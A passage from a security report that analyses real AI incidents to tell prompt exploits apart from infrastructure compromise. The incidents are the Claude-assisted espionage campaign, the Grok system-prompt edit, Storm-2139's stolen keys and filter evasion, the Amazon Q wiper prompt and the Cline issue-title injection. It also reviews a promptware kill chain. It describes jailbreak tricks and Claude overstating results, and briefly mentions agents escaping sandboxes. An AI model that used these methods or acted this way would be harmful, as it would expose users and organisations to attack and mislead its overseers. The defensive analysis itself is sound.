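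A key stolen from one of the trusted organisations would be worse, since it might give the thief access to the less restricted model without any jailbreak. None of the thefts described here is known to have involved such a key. A provider could reduce the risk by accepting those keys only from the organisation's own computers.

It is unclear how much resale adds to the overall threat, because the NCSC does not estimate what share of the attacks used resold access and mentions open models alongside it. An attacker does not need anyone's key if an open-weights model is good enough for the job, so resellers matter mainly to people who want the abilities of the best closed models. The NCSC also found that the attackers' tools gave them no abilities beyond those a typical attacker already had, and that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, although the agents were faster, cheaper and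 more persistent.

Rapid7 (2026), a security vendor, describes a criminal market for jailbreak prompts, stolen accounts and hijacked keys, where some sellers repackage a public model at an inflated price. Buyers also have to send every request through the seller's gateway, which can record it.

Providers could detect some resale of stolen access by comparing each account's traffic with its own history. If a bicycle shop's account has sent questions about wheels and refunds for a year, then suddenly makes thousands of calls an hour about breaking into databases, the provider could notice the change and warn the shop. This works less well for a large software company, whose normal traffic is varied enough to hide a thief's.

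Much of the remedy lies with the owners of keys and servers. The NCSC believes that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, but warns that AI can find a forgotten key in minutes when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. The agent that Symantec caught was instructed to collect API keys from every system it entered, and it could have used any that worked to pay for more attacks.

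## Telling prompt exploits from infrastructure compromise in real incidents

Suppose the bicycle company discovers that the example assistant appears to have emailed forty customers' addresses to a stranger. An outsider may have hidden an instruction in a complaint that the assistant read, or planted a false note in its memory weeks ago. An employee may have edited the system prompt, or an intruder on the gateway may have sent the email directly, without using the model. The email looks the same in all four cases, but each needs a different repair, and the wrong repair lets the attacker do it again.

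### Five questions to ask

Five questions help to separate such cases:

1. Where did the attacker's input enter?
2. Whose permission did it use?
3. What stored state changed?
4. Who else did it affect?
5. Which repair ends it?

The entry point is the earliest place where the attacker got something into the system, such as the chat box, an email or a software update. It is often far from where the damage appears. Permission matters because every action on a computer runs under some account's authority. A jailbreaker usually uses their own account, a thief uses the victim's key, and an injected instruction runs with whatever access the assistant has.

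Stored state is anything the system will read again later, including notes, documents, settings, program files and weights. An attack can continue even when nothing on the victim's computers has changed, because a thief who has copied a key can keep using it. The number of other people affected measures how far the attacker got beyond their own conversation.

The company can answer the last question by considering whether one repair alone would stop the attacker. If it wouldn't, the incident has another part, and the company has to ask all five questions about that part too.

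### The espionage campaign that used Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

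The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing their clients' defences. Their software split each intrusion into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own, such as scanning a network or checking a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved major steps, such as moving from scanning to breaking in.

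This was a jailbreak, because the operators used Claude's normal service to get help that its safeguards are meant to block. They didn't need strange wording, because real security testers ask for the same things. Their main trick was to lie about who they were, and Claude had no way to check.

On Anthropic's side, the incident was a prompt exploit, because the group did not alter the model and Anthropic describes no break-in to its own systems. Over ten days, the company banned the group's accounts as it identified them, and it later improved its classifiers for cyberattacks.

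For the organisations the group broke into, the incident was an infrastructure compromise. In one intrusion, Claude logged in to a database with stolen credentials, copied account details and created a hidden account for later use. Banning the group from Claude would not have removed that account. Anthropic also found signs that the group had passed its access on to other teams, who may not have needed Claude to use it.

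Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic, which could see only what the group did with Claude. The figure for Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure how good that work was. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes reported credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

### The change to Grok's system prompt

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of the Grok bot that answers users on X. Grok then kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said in a statement quoted by VentureBeat that the change was unauthorised and that it directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Neowin (2025) reports that the person who made the change bypassed xAI's review process for prompt changes, and that xAI did not name them.

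Grok followed its system prompt, as developers train models to do, and nobody had jailbroken it. Training it to follow the system prompt more strictly would have made it more likely to follow the unauthorised text, and a jailbreak classifier would have found nothing suspicious in users' messages.

The xAI incident falls on the infrastructure side because the controls on who could edit the prompt failed, although there is no sign that an outsider broke in. xAI responded by adding checks to stop employees from changing prompts without review, which suggests that an employee was responsible.

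Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) describes an earlier case. In February, Grok briefly censored sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, which an xAI co-founder blamed on an employee who had changed the prompt without approval. Three months later, it was still possible to bypass the review of prompt changes.

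xAI also began publishing Grok's system prompts and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. Both measures help people notice an unauthorised change, but only after somebody has made it.

### Storm-2139, where thieves also had to jailbreak

In July 2024, Microsoft found that somebody was using a customer's stolen API key to make sexualised images of celebrities. Microsoft said in May 2025 that it had revoked the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board. In December 2024, it sued the members of the network responsible, which it named Storm-2139.

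The network ran LLMjacking as a business. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, some members wrote the tools, others adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels, and users made the images with them.

Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) describes two obstacles that the users faced. The first was the API key, a string of 52 random characters that the service checks first. A stolen key passed this check. The second was a combination of filters, which screen requests and results for sexual, violent or hateful content, and software that rewrites image prompts to make them safer. A stolen key did not bypass these safeguards, so the users also had to jailbreak the service. When the filters blocked a celebrity's name, some described the person's appearance instead. Others disguised forbidden words with unusual characters.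 The network's software showed when a filter had rejected a prompt, which helped members work out what would get through.

Microsoft alleges that four of the users made forbidden images this way. It accuses three more of using stolen access but says they did not appear to make anything against its rules. If so, those three used stolen access without jailbreaking the model. A jailbreak doesn't require stolen access either, since a paying customer could disguise words to get past the filters.

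These are allegations in a lawsuit, not a court's findings. According to the complaint, the software changed requests on their way to Microsoft and handled the images that came back. Microsoft also writes that members "altered the capabilities of these services", which might suggest that they changed the models, but the complaint's description of the tools doesn't include that.

Neither repair would have been enough by itself. Members could have used the same tricks from new accounts if Microsoft had only revoked the keys, and they could still have run up charges for the keys' owners if it had only improved its filters. Microsoft did both and helped the affected customers improve their security. It also got a court order to seize a website that the network depended on. Members then began to blame each other, and several sent tips to Microsoft's lawyers.

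### The Amazon Q extension, where stolen access delivered a prompt

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant available as an extension for the editor Visual Studio Code. TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* (2025) reports that the extension had nearly a million installations. On 13 July 2025, someone added malicious code to the extension's public repository, and Amazon included the code in version 1.84.0.

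Amazon's cloud business, AWS, traced the break-in to CodeBuild, its service for building and testing software automatically. Anyone can propose a change to a public project, and CodeBuild may run the proposed code to test it. AWS (2025) says the attacker used this to read the repository's access token from the build environment's memory. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the token also had more permissions than it needed, so the attacker could use it to change the extension's code. The hacker's own account, in 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, also begins with a proposed change.

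The malicious code was supposed to start Amazon Q's command-line agent with a prompt to wipe the user's computer and delete their cloud resources.

Accounts differ on whether the code ran. AWS writes that a syntax error prevented it from running, while Wiz's *CodeBreach* reports that it ran on users' machines. The vulnerability description in Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217* seems to resolve this. The code ran when the extension started, but the error stopped it from calling the agent. The prompt never reached the model, so the incident provides no evidence about whether the model would have followed it.

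SC Media reports that the hacker claimed to have made the code defective on purpose, as a warning about Amazon's security. That may be true, but an accidental error would have had the same effect.

The attacker got in through a build system and used a stolen token, so this incident should not be called a prompt injection just because the attacker wrote a prompt. Code already running on a user's computer can often delete files without using a model, so users would not have been safe even if the model had refused every destructive request.

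Amazon Q did have prompt injection flaws, which AWS handled separately. AWS's October bulletin, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), concerns cases in which a user has the assistant open a malicious file during a chat. Instructions in the file could lead the assistant to run certain commands without asking the user. Requiring the user's approval for those commands would help, but replacing a repository token would not.

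In July, AWS replaced the stolen credentials, removed the malicious code and released version 1.85.0. It also told users to remove every copy of 1.84.0, including modified ones, because those copies still contained the faulty code.

### Cline, where a prompt led to a stolen token

The incident involving Cline, another coding agent, happened in the opposite order. On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers set up Claude to sort problem reports submitted on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could submit a report, and Claude could run commands on the machine that processed it. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) calls this setup "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

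An instruction in a report's title was enough to get Claude to install and run a stranger's code in the job that sorted Cline's reports. That job had few permissions of its own, but it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that built Cline's nightly release. An attacker could put altered files in the cache and, when the release job loaded them, steal the tokens used to publish Cline.

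The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and reported it on 1 January. His write-up, *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), lists several more attempts to contact the company, none of which led to a fix. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the sorting job within 30 minutes.

Cline also began replacing its publishing tokens, but it deleted the wrong one for npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. The next day, someone wrote to Khan anonymously, claiming to have working credentials, and he forwarded the message to Cline, which replied that it had revoked them all. On 17 February, someone used the npm token that still worked to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program, which was available for about eight hours.

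The altered version installed the OpenClaw agent on users' computers. In The Hacker News (2026), Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs calls the overall impact low, because OpenClaw is not malicious and the installation did not start its background service.

In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) traced the attack to a problem report from 28 January, well before Khan published. Someone had apparently found the public copy of Cline where Khan tested the flaw and reused his prompt. Bargury thinks this person was a bug hunter, because the same account had also attacked a test project that another company had opened to bug hunters. He strongly objects to Cline's low severity rating. The damage was small, but the attacker could have used the same access to send users real malware.

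This prompt injection worked without a jailbreak of Claude's safety training. Installing a package is routine in software work, so there was no refusal to overcome. Claude complied every time in Khan's tests.

Once the attacker had the token, they no longer needed Claude. Cline ended the prompt exploit on 9 February by removing the sorting job, but the compromise lasted until Cline revoked the right token eight days later.

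### The answers compared

The espionage campaign has two rows because the answers differ for Anthropic and for the organisations the group broke into.

| Incident | Where the input entered | Whose permission it used | Stored state that changed | Others affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, at Anthropic | Prompts to Claude Code | The group's Claude accounts | None reported | No other Claude users reported | Ban the accounts and improve the classifiers |
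| Espionage campaign, at the victims | Flaws in their systems | Stolen logins | A hidden database account, in one case | The organisations and their users | Remove the intruders' access and replace credentials |
| Grok | The system prompt | Probably an employee's | The system prompt | Users of the bot on X | Restore the prompt and enforce review |
| Storm-2139 | API requests | Stolen customer keys | None reported in the models | The keys' owners and the people depicted | Revoke the keys and improve the filters |
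| Amazon Q | A proposed change to public code | A stolen repository token | The extension's code | Users who installed version 1.84.0 | Replace the token and the release |
| Cline | The title of a problem report | Claude's, then a stolen npm token | The build cache and a published release | Users who installed the altered version | Remove the sorting job, revoke the token and replace the release |

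The questions are meant for incidents with an outside attacker, but a compromise can happen without one. In 2026, some AI agents left the sandboxes in which developers were testing them.

### The view that the two differ in kind

Many of these answers fit a simple division between exploiting what a model has learned and breaking the permissions that code enforces. The argument for treating these as different in kind goes roughly as follows:

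1. A model refuses a request because training has made refusal likely, and how likely depends on the wording.
2. A server refuses a request because code has checked a credential or a permission, whatever the wording.
3. An attacker therefore defeats a model by finding the right words, and a server by breaking its permissions.
4. A defender can revoke a credential or correct faulty code for good, but training only makes a model's failures rarer.
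5. Weaknesses that arise differently and need different repairs are different in kind.

Storm-2139 supports this argument well. The users got past the key check and the filters by separate means, and some seem to have needed only to get past the key check. Grok is also good evidence, because the controls on editing failed while the model's learned behaviour worked as intended.

The third premise is too simple, though. The keys and tokens in the Storm-2139, Amazon Q and Cline incidents were genuine, and the computers that accepted them applied their rules correctly. A stolen key works for much the same reason as an injected instruction, because the system cannot verify who is really behind it.

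But the fourth premise still holds. After Cline revoked the right npm token, nobody could use it again, however they phrased the request. If Cline had instead trained Claude to ignore the attacker's sentence, the attacker could have tried a different wording.

### The promptware kill chain

Brodt and colleagues think that this way of looking at prompt attacks misses how much they have changed. They argue that these attacks have become a kind of malware, which they call promptware. A kill chain is a list of the stages an intrusion may pass through, and theirs has seven:

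1. **Initial access:** the attacker's text gets into the context window.
2. **Privilege escalation:** a jailbreak gets the model to do something it would otherwise refuse.
3. **Reconnaissance:** the prompt has the model find out which files and tools it can reach.
4. **Persistence:** the text stays in a memory or a document store.
5. **Command and control:** the model fetches new orders from the attacker.
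6. **Lateral movement:** the attack spreads to other users, programs or devices.
7. **Actions on objective:** the attacker steals data or money, or runs code.

The argument for treating malicious prompts as malware has three premises. Malware is defined by what it does, not by the language it is written in. A prompt can do the same things as malware by using an application's permissions. Documented attacks now go through several of the same stages as malware. The conclusion is that developers need defences at every stage, rather than only trying to keep malicious text out.

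The evidence for the third premise comes from their 36 incidents and studies:

| Period | Cases | Cases with four or more stages | Average number of stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 | 3.8 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 | 4.0 |

The averages, calculated from their counts, rise mostly between 2023 and 2024, and the first average is based on three cases. No attack reached more than five stages.

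Four stages also sounds like more than it is, because all 36 cases involve initial access and an objective, and 33 involve some form of privilege escalation. A four-stage attack therefore usually adds only one stage to those three, which for EchoLeak is persistence. The table is good evidence that attackers can do more with a prompt than they could in 2023, but not that prompt attacks usually develop like a full intrusion.

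Some of Brodt and colleagues' cases support the opposing view. Only two attacks achieved command and control through prompts alone. In several others, a prompt got the model to run code, and ordinary malware carried out the rest of the attack. They write that the model served "only as the initial access vector" in these cases. They also exclude conventional software exploits from promptware, even in applications that use a model, because no prompt starts them. They therefore accept a boundary much like the one in the first argument.

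Of the five incidents, Cline fits the kill chain best. The attacker's prompt got in through a problem report, altered files stayed in the cache, and the attack moved from the job that sorts reports to the release job and then to users' computers. But only the first step needed the prompt.

The espionage campaign also went through most stages of the kill chain, but inside the victims' networks. The group used Claude as a tool and did not need to plant prompts in the victims' own AI applications, which makes the campaign closer to an ordinary intrusion with a model doing the work. The Amazon Q attacker broke in before using any prompt. The Storm-2139 and Grok incidents provide little evidence for the kill chain.

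The kill chain is most useful to investigators, because it is a reminder to look for what happened after the injection. It doesn't show that the stages share a weakness. Brodt and colleagues themselves recommend different defences for different stages, such as safety training against jailbreaks, separate search indexes against persistence and restricted tools against lateral movement. It therefore makes sense to keep the distinction between prompt exploits and infrastructure compromise, but to apply it to each step of an incident rather than to the whole incident.

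### How the response differs

Retraining a classifier is a response to prompts that got through, as in the espionage campaign and Storm-2139. Suspending the account used in the attack helps in the meantime, unless it belongs to someone whose key was stolen.

If the attacker's text is still in the system, as in memory poisoning, responders must clean the memory and remove the source of the text. If the attacker changed the system prompt, they must restore it and fix the controls that allowed the change. Brodt and colleagues list a more drastic method, which continually resets the whole environment and changes its storage keys. This limits how long an attack can last, but they rate the loss of usability as high. The bicycle company's assistant, for example, might have to ask returning customers to explain their problems again.

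Revoking keys works quickly and completely if the owner revokes the right ones. Cline checked its revocations on a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page did not list the stolen token. Cline now tests whether the old credential has stopped working. It has also stopped using long-lived npm tokens and publishes only through an automated process that links each version to a particular build. This removes a secret that attackers could steal, but it would not stop an attacker who controlled the build process, as LiteLLM's second compromise showed.

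Rebuilding servers is the slowest and most disruptive response, and it is necessary when an intruder has been able to run code on a machine and may have left another way in. The company should save the logs and revoke the old keys immediately, but put new keys only on the rebuilt server, because the intruder may be able to copy any keys put on the old one.

The bicycle company can use its logs to work out which of these it needs. If the assistant read a strange complaint and then called the email tool, the company should delete the complaint and restrict the tool. If the instruction came from a saved note, it should clean the memory. If the system prompt was edited, someone with access to it probably made the change.

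If the model's log contains no call to the email tool, somebody probably sent the message from the gateway, and the company should rebuild the server and replace every credential on it. An intruder there could have altered the logs, so a copy stored elsewhere is much better evidence. Without one, it is safer to assume that the server is compromised, because an unnecessary rebuild takes a few days' work, while an intruder who remains can steal more addresses.
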